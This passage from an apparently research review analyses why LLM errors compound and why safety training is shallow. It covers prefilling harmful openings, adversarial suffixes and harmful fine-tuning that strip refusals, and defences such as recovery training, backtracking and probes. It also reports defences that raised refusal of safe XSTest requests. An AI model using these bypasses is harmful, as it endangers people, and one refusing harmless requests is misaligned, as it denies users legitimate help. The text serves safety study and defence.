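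Entropy depends only on how predictable the next token is. Once a model has written the wrong actor's first name, the surname and the next few words may be easy to predict, so its entropy falls. The reference model, given the same false text, may still assign quite different probabilities to what comes next.

The disagreement doesn't last long either. In Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation rose from 0.75 to 1.51 and then settled at 0.82. The rise had a half-life of 4.4 tokens, and in a later experiment the model's answers averaged one claim about every 30 tokens. Most of the rise would therefore have disappeared well before a typical next claim, so it seems unlikely to carry an error through a whole answer.

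Chakrabarti also reports that variance makes up a growing share of the squared disagreement, from 31% in Qwen3-1.7B to 49% in Qwen3-14B. Both the variance and the squared bias shrank with model size, but the squared bias shrank faster. This tends to happen whenever a model gets closer to its reference, because the bias is the KL divergence, which is about half of E[δ²] for small differences, and squaring it makes it much smaller. If O gave the two tokens in the example probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the variance would make up 99% of the total instead of 91%. The growing share may therefore only reflect that larger models are more like the reference.

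Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, also split errors into bias and variance, but measured how much a model's final answers vary between repeated samples. In Qwen3 models, the share of error due to variance fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Their method doesn't measure whether one error leads to another.

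### Relative and absolute decline

The main evidence for the headline comes from comparing error rates at the start and end of an answer. Chakrabarti estimated both rates with a regression and defined degradation as the increase divided by the starting rate. The table gives the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++. The final error rates and the percentage-point increases are calculated from the paper's other figures.

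| Model | Error rate at start | Error rate at end | Relative rise | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 13.9% | 8.8 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 48.5% | 18.6 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 86.6% | 22.9 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 96.6% | 20.5 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 82.1% | 15.4 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 152.8% | 17.0 | 1.14 |

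The largest model's error rate has by far the biggest relative rise, but the model is still much more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest model is at the start. In percentage points, the error rate rises most in the 4B model.

The relative measure makes degradation look smaller in models that start with high error rates. On the biographies, Qwen3-0.6B gets 97.0% of its first claims wrong, so its error rate can rise by at most 3.1% in relative terms. The paper's claim that degradation grows "up to 39×" appears to come from dividing Qwen3-32B's relative rise of 229.6% by Qwen3-1.7B's 5.8%. But the 1.7B model gets 90.1% of its first claims wrong, so even if every claim at the end of its answers had been false, its relative rise would have been 11%, and the larger model would still have seemed to degrade 21 times as much.

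Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an error rate p, are a fairer scale because they have no upper limit. Adding 1 to the log-odds would raise an error rate of 63.0% to 82.2%, a relative increase of 31%, and a rate of 11.1% to 25.3%, a relative increase of 128%. So even if position in the answer affected both models' log-odds equally, the more accurate model would seem to degrade about four times as fast when measured by relative increase.

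Some of the trend remains on this scale. In all three families, the effect on LongFact++ is larger in the biggest model than in the smallest, although most of the increase in Qwen3 comes between 0.6B and 4B. The biographies don't show a consistent trend. The rise in log-odds is 1.78 for Qwen3-4B and 1.65 for Qwen3-32B, and it falls from 1.17 to 0.32 between the two OLMo models. Larger models don't always make fewer errors at the end. Qwen3-32B finishes the biographies with about 45% of its claims wrong, compared with 36% for Qwen3-14B, though the uncertainty in both estimates is large.

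### What follows a false claim

Chakrabarti also compared how often a claim was false after a true claim and after a false one, using LongFact++ answers that contained at least one true and one false claim.

| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
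| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

The ratio rises steadily with size, but from 1.7B upwards the difference in points hardly changes. Most of the later rise in the ratio comes from larger models making fewer errors after true claims. The odds ratio also changes little, from about 2.3 at 1.7B to 2.4 at 8B. When Chakrabarti repeated the test with greedy decoding on 32 prompts, the ratio peaked at 2.14 in the 4B model and was 1.66 at 8B and 1.79 at 14B.

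A false claim may also precede another because both concern a subject the model knows little about. Comparing only mixed answers, which contain both true and false claims, doesn't rule this out, because those answers can still differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose that each claim has a 20% chance of being false in half of the answers and a 60% chance in the other half, and that no claim affects the next. If the answers are long, nearly all of them will be mixed. Across all the answers, a claim is false 50% of the time after a false claim and 33% of the time after a true one, a ratio of 1.5 without any snowballing.

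### Do models run out of facts they know?

Later claims may also be harder. *FActScore* (2023), which introduced the biography benchmark, reports that accuracy fell later in the answer for every model tested, and suggests two likely reasons. Errors may spread, and the facts that models mention early, such as nationality and profession, are more common in training data. Chakrabarti's regression accounts for some answers being harder overall than others, but not for facts getting more obscure as an answer continues.

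Chakrabarti tried to address this by splitting the WildHallucinations subjects into those with a Wikipedia page and those without. Accuracy fell significantly in 10 of 11 models on subjects with a page and in 6 of 11 on subjects without one. But even a person with a Wikipedia page can have a well-known profession and an obscure childhood. If models start with the facts they know best, we'd expect a clearer decline on familiar subjects, because even the first claims about unfamiliar ones are hard to get right.

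Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested these explanations separately on GPT-4o. When they asked for biographies of about 500 words instead of 100, the share of accurate facts fell from 94.5% to 90.5%. They then made the first sentence of a biography false, for example by changing the date of birth, and had the model continue. The text after the false sentence was 91.17% accurate, compared with 90.79% after the original. Within each biography, the correlation between errors, measured relative to that biography's own average, was only about 0.1 for adjacent facts and close to zero for facts further apart.

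Longer text alone made little difference to accuracy. A 200-word section on someone's career stayed about 92.5% accurate whether the section before it was short or long. But accuracy fell when the model had to write more about a single topic. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and another 400 on their career, 86.02% of the facts were accurate, compared with 88.27% when each 400-word answer covered both topics. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can reliably produce.

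However, their planted error, a wrong birthday, didn't require any further false claims, whereas a model that wrongly says 9677 isn't prime needs a false factor to support its answer. Their results are good evidence that a minor error early in a biography needn't spoil the rest, but they don't rule out snowballing when later claims have to support the first. They also tested only one model, so they can't show whether size matters.

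### Reducing the variance

Chakrabarti also tried to change the models' behaviour directly. At selected positions, the experiment replaced the model's probabilities with

Q(x) ∝ P_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

where μ is the average disagreement. The squared term lowers the probability of tokens whose disagreement is far from this average, λ sets how strongly, and ν keeps the average itself at μ. This reduces the variance without changing the average gap between the two models. Across six models, it removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. In Qwen3-14B, for example, the share of false claims fell from 21.9% to 8.8%.

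These figures are probably too high for the typical effect. Chakrabarti picked the best of several settings for each model after seeing the results, and calls the outcome a ceiling. The tests on the Qwen3 and OLMo models also used only 20 to 23 answers each. Increasing the variance brought little or no improvement in those models, which suggests that not just any disturbance would have helped. This check doesn't cover the two Llama models because the method failed to increase their variance.

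The reference model determined where to intervene and which tokens became less likely. The experiment therefore shows that a stronger model can steer a weaker one away from false claims even when the average disagreement is held fixed, but not that the earlier false claims caused the later ones.

A second experiment was meant to test that link. Chakrabarti took pairs of consecutive false claims and reduced the variance only in the text between them, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But the pairs were chosen because both claims were false, so resampling the text for any reason would probably have made some of the second claims true. In the mixed answers, Qwen3-8B followed a false claim with another only about half of the time. In this experiment, its second claim was still false 61% or 67% of the time, depending on the setting. These rates come from different samples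 of answers, but a control that resampled the text without reducing the variance could show how much of the improvement came from chance.

### Planting errors in the context

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier errors from that of harder facts by planting errors in a task whose difficulty stays the same, keeping a running sum. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the new total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured how often the model correctly added the next number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right.

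The more errors Sinha and colleagues inserted into the earlier answers, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This held even for models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at that turn when all the earlier answers were correct. In their abstract, the researchers conclude only that greater size doesn't solve the problem, though they write in one caption that it makes the problem worse. The larger models still completed more turns before making a mistake.

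*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also changes a model's own previous answers and reports that earlier errors affect later answers. It reports that the length of the text has a separate negative effect, which soon levels off.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. They report that accuracy usually fell more in smaller models. On 132 graduate-level science questions, one incorrect solution lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 47.8% to 27.1% and Qwen3-32B's from 57.6% to 34.2%. In relative terms, accuracy fell by 43% in the smaller model and 41% in the larger one, but the error rate rose by 40% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. Which model seems more affected therefore depends on whether we compare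 accuracy or error rates.

The two studies also differ on whether reasoning helps. In the running-sum task, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning didn't refer to those answers, perhaps because the task could be done one turn at a time. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested had to examine the incorrect solutions, and most still did worse when the prompt told them the solutions were wrong.

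## Is safety weak only after the opening, or at every position?

On the third view, a chat model is unsafe after a bad opening because safety training changed little beyond the first few tokens. The alternative is that a model continues whatever kind of text came before, and the opening is just the earliest place where harmful text can begin. In the running-sum task, errors scattered through a model's earlier answers made its later answers less accurate. Harmful text may have a similar effect, in which case the opening would have no special importance for safety.

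Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue for this alternative in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They also find that a refusal well under way can be diverted into a harmful answer. They counted a response as harmful if its next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, so their rates of harmful responses may include some that were only evasive or incoherent.

This finding suggests that a safe opening doesn't protect the rest of the response, which is consistent with the KL results. If a chat model's later predictions are close to its base model's, it should continue harmful text about as readily as the base model would, even after a refusal. Both sides can therefore agree that safety is weak at later positions, but they disagree about why training left it weak there.

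### Small gradients after a confident prediction

Lyu and colleagues call the tendency to continue a line of text autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of texts if, for every text and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the model always predicts the next token with near certainty:

P_base(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) > 1 − ε, for all t > t_c

Computer code is a good example, since the first lines of a program often leave few choices for the rest. Any finite text satisfies the definition if t_c lies beyond its end, so it is useful only when t_c is small. Lyu and colleagues assume that the property holds for both refusals and harmful answers after their first few tokens, partly because Qi, Panda and colleagues found that base models usually continue a refusal once an experimenter has started it.

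They argue that before safety training, the model is unlikely to answer a harmful request with "I cannot", but once those words are there, it already predicts the rest of the refusal confidently. Confident predictions produce small gradients, so the later tokens of a refusal barely change the model's parameters. Training mainly raises the probability of the first few tokens and leaves later predictions much as they were. If a response starts harmfully instead, the model tends to continue it, just as it would have continued a refusal.

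The mathematical core of this argument is a bound on how much later predictions respond to training:

‖∇_θ p‖ < C√(2ε), for all t > t_c

Here p is the list of probabilities for the next token, and θ is the model's parameters. The left side measures how much those probabilities would change if the parameters changed slightly. The model gives a probability of at most ε to anything other than the expected token, and C is a limit on how strongly the parameters affect the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

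The square root comes from softmax. Let A be the matrix of how much each probability changes when each score changes. Its entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for a token's own score and −pᵢpⱼ for another token's score, so they all approach zero when one token has nearly all the probability. If only two tokens are possible and one has probability p, the overall size of A is 2p(1 − p). The table below compares this with the limit that Lyu and colleagues prove.

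| Probability of the expected token | Size of A with two tokens | Limit, √(2ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

### Measured probabilities of about one half

To check their assumption, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token in these responses. For both refusals and harmful answers, the average probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than close to 1. They call this evidence for a "soft" version of the property.

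With ε at 0.5, the bound is C. But A is at most 0.5 whatever the probabilities are, so the left side can't exceed C/2. The bound adds information only when the expected token has a probability above 87.5%.

Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, where many wordings mean the same thing. This reasonably defends their claim about behaviour, since a model can be almost certain to keep refusing even when "can't" and "cannot" are both likely next words. It is a weaker defence of their claim about gradients, because the training loss depends on the exact token. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores has a size between 1 − p and √2 × (1 − p). If later tokens have an average probability of 0.5, their gradients would average at least 0.5 in size, over a third of the maximum for any token. A long refusal also has many more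 later tokens than early ones.

The argument might still hold on average over the training data. Suppose half the refusals continue with "can't" and half with "cannot", and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. The gradients from the two sets of examples would cancel out, so the average gradient at later positions would be small. The base model would already match the distribution of refusals in the data, even though it doesn't predict any particular word with certainty. We can't determine whether this happens from the average probability of single tokens.

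The bound also describes the base model before training begins. A theorem in the paper extends the result to K training steps, on condition that the learning rate η is small enough:

η ≤ (√(ε₀ + ε₂) − √ε₀) / (αKG)

ε₀ is the value of ε at the start, ε₂ is how far later predictions may move, and G is the largest size the loss gradient can have. α is a constant that depends on how sensitive the later predictions are, and it is never less than C/√2. Because K is in the denominator, more steps require smaller ones, so the condition limits the total distance that training can move the parameters.

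That limit can be very tight. Suppose ε₀ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.05. If the scores at the first positions are no more sensitive to the parameters than the later ones, the same condition prevents any first-token probability from changing by more than about 0.10, which is far too little to turn a model that usually complies into one that usually refuses. The theorem can describe successful safety training only if the scores at the early positions are much more sensitive, which Lyu and colleagues don't show. They assume that training succeeds at the start of the response and prove only that later predictions stay nearly the same.

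### Responses that training never visits

Qi, Panda and colleagues give the simpler explanation that training almost never includes a response that has gone wrong. This explanation doesn't depend on the size of the gradients. Even large gradients at the later tokens of a refusal would mainly teach the model to continue refusing, not to abandon a harmful answer halfway through. Lyu and colleagues want to explain KL measurements made on harmful answers, which training on refusals alone doesn't contain.

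Their theorem also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The rejected response can be a full harmful answer, so the model does train on later harmful tokens. However, neither response in the pair begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Qi, Qiu and colleagues also report, in *Shallow Preference Signals*, that the signal distinguishing preferred responses is often concentrated in the early tokens. Training on such data could produce shallow safety even if gradients were equally strong at every position.

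Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that during reinforcement learning, a safety-trained model starts too few harmful answers to learn how to abandon them. In one environment in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), two 7B base models learned to behave harmfully, while chat models of the same size learned little or no harmful behaviour from the same kind of training. The paper concludes that safety training had similarly made harmful responses too rare to be reinforced.

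### When the outcome is already settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers another explanation for training that scores whole responses for harm. In this account, a token matters for training only if it can still change how harmful the response will be. Let hₜ be the expected harm score after t tokens, averaged over the ways the model might continue. The contribution of position t to the gradient is

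Gₜ = E[ Cov( hₜ, ∇_θ ln P(yₜ | earlier text) ) ]

The covariance is taken over the possible next tokens, and the average E is taken over texts that the model itself writes. The covariance is zero if every possible next token leads to the same expected harm. Young defines the harm horizon as the position by which the tokens written so far fully determine the harm score, and proves that later positions contribute nothing to the gradient.

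Suppose a model opens helpfully half the time and with a refusal the other half. Its response is harmful 97% of the time after a helpful opening and 3% after a refusal. The variance of the outcome is 0.25, of which the opening accounts for 0.47², or about 0.22. All the later tokens together account for the remaining 12%, so they have much less influence on training.

Young's account doesn't require the model to be confident about its next word, as the argument from autoregressive consistency does. The model could choose among dozens of words and still learn nothing, provided they all led to the same outcome. Young's account therefore fits probabilities of around 0.5 more easily.

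But the outcome isn't always settled early. In the prefilling experiments, many of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies stayed below the highest harm rating even after forty tokens of a harmful answer, so some training signal should remain at that point. The model would rarely receive it, though, because the average in Young's formula covers only texts the model writes, and these seldom include such answers. The formula therefore includes the simpler explanation too.

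### Incomplete learning

Bach and colleagues attribute the problem to a token's position in the response. They argue that the training signal weakens at later positions because later tokens depend on longer stretches of text and influence fewer predictions than early tokens do. As a result, safety training only partly changes the model's preferences at those positions.

This description of how transformers learn is doubtful. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, and the loss at the hundredth token passes back through as many layers as the loss at the first. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size for each position, but the results they report by position are differences between the models' predictions.

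Besides measuring KL divergence, they counted base-favoured tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. At the first three positions, they found about 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. From about the fifteenth position onwards, the counts were 35 and 25. Most were punctuation, formatting marks or common words rather than anything harmful.

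These counts are hard to interpret. If two models' predictions differ at all, each model must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does, and a count doesn't show how large the differences are. Bach and colleagues explain the high early counts as competition between the two models' preferences, and the lower later counts as a sign of insufficient training. The counts also come from comparing base Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some differences may come from the change of version.

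Their most useful evidence comes from lowering the scores of tokens favoured by the base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote. The share of harmful replies after a supplied opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while eight of nine general benchmarks changed by no more than 1.2 points. This pushed the model further in the direction chat training had already moved it. Since that made it much safer, the differences between the chat and base models must have contained some information about safety even after a bad opening.

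On this account, later positions are partly trained, whereas under the theorem from Lyu and colleagues they stay close to the base model. The KL divergence of about 0.5 that Bach and colleagues measured at later positions fits partial training better. But their experiment supplied openings of only four tokens, so the model may have returned to a refusal at the fifth or sixth token, where the effects of safety training are still fairly strong. Applying the penalty only after the twentieth token would show whether the later differences are useful on their own.

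### Refusal and the rest of safety

Even if refusals depend mainly on the opening, other aspects of a model's safety might not. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are cautious about the shallow-alignment hypothesis. They accept that researchers have located parts of the refusal mechanism in some models, and can strengthen or suppress refusals by changing those parts. They say this supports the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but doesn't show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter".

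Those studies concern where refusal is located inside the network, which is a separate question from where it appears in a response. A single direction in the activations could control refusal and be available at every token, and a model could refuse only in its first few words even if many parts of the network contributed to that refusal.

Ulurmak and Kurban also say that the early-token results apply to the models and attacks that Qi and colleagues tested, and don't establish that every safety-trained model has the same shallow structure. The results from Lyu and colleagues are similarly limited, since they come from a few open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues find an internal signal of harmfulness that becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, so a model may recognise harm even when it fails to refuse.

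### A measurement that would separate the accounts

The final model alone can't tell us why its later predictions changed so little. Researchers would need to safety-train an open base model and record how much each token contributes to the gradient. For each token, they would also record its position, the probability the base model gave it, and how much it changed the chance of a harmful ending, which they could estimate by resampling. The most informative cases would be later tokens that the base model considered unlikely, because the three accounts make different predictions about them:

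| Account | Unlikely later token that doesn't affect the outcome | Unlikely later token that decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions (Lyu and colleagues) | Strong signal | Strong signal |
| Settled outcome (Young) | Weak signal | Strong signal |
| Late position (Bach and colleagues) | Weak signal | Weak signal |

Researchers would have to repeat the measurement for each type of training, because the theorem from Lyu and colleagues covers imitation and training on preference pairs, while Young's formula covers training on a score for the whole response.

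Some results are evidence against position as the main cause. In *ShallowDefend*, a model assesses the conversation before deciding whether to help, and the largest change came near the deciding token rather than at the start. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also produced large changes at points scattered through the response. Both results could fit either of the other two accounts, because a deciding token may be both unlikely under the base model and important for the outcome.

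Researchers could test whether missing examples are enough to explain the weakness by training two copies of the same base model on the same refusals, with some refusals placed after part of a harmful answer in one copy's data. If the gradients at those refusals were as large as at ordinary openings, and the later predictions changed as much, the missing examples would be enough to explain it. If the gradients were much smaller even though the base model assigned refusals the same low probability in both places, later positions would be harder to train for some other reason.

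## Can a model be made to recover from a bad opening?

When Zhang, Press and colleagues described snowballing, they suggested training models on examples in which an answer goes wrong and is then corrected, but they had no way to try it. Qi and colleagues tried a safety version of this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 256 examples that each combine a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model reads the request and the beginning of the harmful answer, then learns to write the refusal from that point, even mid-sentence, which almost never happens in ordinary training text.

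### Training on bad starts

Let x be the harmful request, h the harmful answer and r the refusal. Let z be a harmless request and y the reply that the original model gave to it. The training minimises

0.2 × E[ −ln P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) ] + 0.8 × E[ −ln P(y | z) ]

where E is an average over the examples. Half of the time k is zero, so the model practises an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. The first term covers only the refusal, so the model reads the harmful tokens without learning to write them. The second term discourages the model from changing its replies to harmless requests.

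The table gives the share of harmful replies on HEx-PHI before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 harmful tokens supplied | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 harmful tokens supplied | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

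General quality fell slightly, as the win rate against replies from an older OpenAI model dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also increased the KL divergence from the base model at the later tokens of harmful answers, where the original chat model had differed little from the base model.

We would not expect 256 examples to have such a large effect if later positions were hard to train, as Bach and colleagues suspect. The result fits the simpler explanation that training normally gives a model no practice at changing course after a bad opening. But it doesn't help us choose between the first view and the third, since that practice should help if either is true.

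The training worked less well against optimised text in the request. That text stays in the context and may keep making a refusal less likely at every later token, whereas a supplied opening leaves the request unchanged.

The openings in these tests were also all within the range of lengths used in training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested much longer ones. They gave Gemma-2-9B the first 500 tokens of harmful answers from four benchmarks and looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. The ordinary chat model refused in at most 1.3% of cases, and a version with recovery training refused in 47% to 61%. If they kept the original training range of 1 to 100 tokens, the effect of the training carried over to much longer openings, though the model was far from reliable on them.

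Further training also easily removed the ability to recover. Just 50 steps on ordinary instructions cut the refusal rate from 90% to 10% when the answer began with 100 supplied harmful tokens. Qi and colleagues had reported that recovery training helped Llama-2-7B-Chat stay safe during harmless fine-tuning. Both findings could be right, because a model may keep refusing direct requests after it loses the ability to turn back partway through an answer.

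### Protecting the opening during later training

Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes a model's first few tokens most, so Qi and colleagues also tried holding those tokens in place. Their objective multiplies the ordinary gradient at each token by a weight,

w = 2 / (1 + (P_new / P_old)^β)

where P_old is the probability that the original chat model gives the token and P_new is its probability under the model in training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it originally was. A larger β makes it shrink faster. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

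Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1. The weight is then 0.18 if the token is in the first position, 0.0002 in each of the next four and 0.77 later on, so training almost stops changing the opening but can still change the rest of the reply.

After harmful fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 88.9% of the time without these weights and 4.6% with them. For Gemma's chat version, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. The weights also reduced Llama's rate after two other kinds of harmful training, from 79.5% to 8.1% and from 90.9% to 10.9%.

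Models could still learn from harmless data with the weighted version of fine-tuning, though Llama learned less maths. Ordinary fine-tuning on school maths problems raised its accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, while the weighted version raised it to only 37.4%, a gain about a quarter smaller. Gemma's accuracy on the same task was no lower with the weighted version, and on summaries and database queries the two methods differed by at most 1.6 points in either model.

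This method keeps the model from learning a bad opening, but it wouldn't help the model recover once a harmful answer had begun. The result supports the third view, because we would expect protecting five tokens to achieve much less if refusals depended on the whole response. The first view can also explain it, since a model that still opens with a refusal tends to finish it. The protection depends on who runs the training, because a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose the weights, but someone with their own copy of the model can leave them out.

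### A second opening partway through

Another approach gives the model a new opening after it has started to write. Chat models read conversations in which markers show where each turn begins, and safety training teaches them to refuse harmful requests immediately after the marker for their own turn. In Any-Depth Alignment, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues copy the unfinished response at intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and add that marker to the end of the copy. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system returns it and stops. Otherwise, the system discards the copy and continues the original response.

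The model's behaviour changes a great deal even though its parameters stay the same. Gemma-2-9B refused in 79% to 94% of cases, depending on the benchmark, after being given 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in fewer than a quarter of cases after 100 harmful tokens without the inserted marker, but in more than 95% of cases after 500 tokens with it.

This test is useful because the harmful text stays in the context. If that text alone determined what came next, the marker would make little difference. The marker seems to matter because it presents the text as finished and puts the model back at a position where it has learned to refuse. The third view would predict this result. The consistency view is also compatible with it if the tendency to continue a text is weaker across a boundary between turns.

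A second version of the method uses a probe on the activations at the inserted marker to classify the response as harmful or harmless, without waiting for the model to write a refusal. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe caught between 99.7% and 100% of the harmful answers at 500 tokens. A check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the response is, because the system can reuse earlier computation.

Before the response begins, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlap considerably. They become easier to separate at markers inserted further into the response, but harder to separate at the last token the model itself has written. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm better as the response goes on, but that ordinary generation doesn't trigger this detection.

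A simpler explanation for the clearer signal is that a longer harmful answer contains more evidence of harm. A separate safety classifier from IBM, given the same 500 tokens, flagged 95.6% to 99.6% of the answers. The growing signal is therefore good evidence that the model can detect harm late in a response, but it doesn't show that the model had detected it by the first word. As with GPT-4's rejection of its own false factors, spotting a problem in finished text is easier than avoiding it in advance.

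In some models, the probe could also detect harmful answers even when the model did not refuse. On a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, the inserted marker produced refusals less reliably, but the probe still caught nearly all the harmful answers. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning on Gemma-2-9B, the probe still caught over 99% of harmful answers when 100 harmful tokens were supplied. Fine-tuning can therefore remove the refusal while leaving the information it relies on largely intact.

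### Discarding some or all of the text

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains the model to interrupt itself, without relying on an outside system. When the model detects that it has begun an unsafe answer, it writes a special reset token and starts again from the beginning. The user's final copy contains only the text after the reset. The model can reset at most once per response, which makes the skill easier to teach with standard chat-training methods.

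The discarded text stays in the context while the model writes its second attempt. The paper reports that the second attempt is almost always safe, and suggests that having the first in context may even help. As with the inserted marker, this result counts against a strong form of the consistency view. An unsafe passage in the context doesn't force an unsafe continuation if the model has learned that a certain token cancels it.

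A full reset makes sense when the opening is bad, but it discards good text when a long answer contains only one bad sentence. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore trains models to go back to any point and replace the text from there. If the fault is a 20-token sentence ending at token 900, a reset discards all 900 tokens, while going back to the start of the sentence discards 20. An operator can also adjust how readily the model backtracks for each safety policy, or turn backtracking off for a particular policy.

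*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) points out that if a different model writes the safe replacements in the training examples, they may be unlike anything the model in training would write itself. The paper therefore proposes a new way to generate the examples.

### Choosing the first token

A developer can also control how a reply opens. Gu and colleagues collect a model's refusals to a small set of harmful requests and record how often each token comes first. They then draw the first token of every reply from that distribution, whether the request is harmful or not, and let the model write the rest as usual.

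The first token of a refusal is nearly always "I". It began every refusal collected from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the pattern isn't limited to small or old models. The defence, however, was tested only on four smaller models.

Across eight kinds of adversarial request, the average share of replies without a refusal phrase fell from 78.5% to 8.0% for Vicuna-7B, from 50.8% to 15.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 11.0% to 1.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. A phrase search can miss a reply that apologises and then helps, so two people checked 50 replies per model that the search had classed as harmless and found no harmful continuations.

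After the forced token "I", the model can continue with "cannot" or with "can help you with that", and on harmless requests it usually does help. The forced token therefore rules out openings such as "Sure" but leaves the choice between refusing and helping to the second token, which still depends on the request. If the opening alone determined the reply, the model would refuse harmless requests too. The opening matters here because it interacts with information about the request already in the activations, which gives some support to the second view as well as the third.

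The restriction causes problems when a reply shouldn't begin with a sentence. Even after the researchers removed the introductory text, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a programming benchmark fell from 72.0% to 63.4%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 58.5% to 51.8%. Gu and colleagues call the losses on code and maths extremely marginal, which is fair for maths but not for a drop of almost nine points on code. The method also can't help a model recover from a bad opening, because it acts only on the first token.

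### Writing down a decision first

*ShallowDefend* keeps the early decision but makes it explicit. At each turn, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. The method is meant for conversations that spread a harmful purpose over several innocent-looking messages.

They know in advance whether each training conversation is harmful, so the main version of the reward is very simple:

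R = 1 if the decision fits the conversation and the reply isn't empty, and 0 otherwise

Without the second condition, a model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and then stopping. In another version, a separate classifier judges the reply itself, and the model may also redirect the user to something safe.

With the simple reward, the average share of safe replies on five sets of these conversations rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Asking the untrained models to use the same format raised the averages only to 66.3% and 71.8%. The trained models did worst against attacks written by people, where Llama gave safe replies 58.5% of the time and Qwen 75.2%.

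When the researchers removed the decision from the format and kept the assessment, safety fell on every set, and against attacks written by people it fell below that of the original model. Reasoning before the reply was therefore not enough without a stated decision. Removing the assessment instead reduced safety much less, though the model then refused more harmless requests. In a further test, the researchers overwrote the decision with a refusal, and every reply that followed was safe, even before training.

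This is good evidence for the first view. The tendency that leads a model from a mistaken "No" to a false factor also leads it from a written "refuse" to an actual refusal. Overwriting the decision could also make replies less safe, although training made the models more resistant to this. The method still depends on an early commitment, and it improves safety by giving the model a better basis for that commitment.

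### Harmless requests refused

A model can become safer simply by refusing more requests. Researchers often test for this with XSTest, a benchmark that includes 250 safe requests containing words that sound dangerous. The table shows the share of these safe requests that each model refused.

| Remedy | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Gemma-2-9B | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Chosen first token | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.2% | 42.4% |
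| Chosen first token | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Chosen first token | Gemma-2-9B | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| Written decision, simple reward | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| Written decision, judged reply | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 21.6% |
| Written decision, simple reward | Qwen3-8B | 7.2% | 26.4% |
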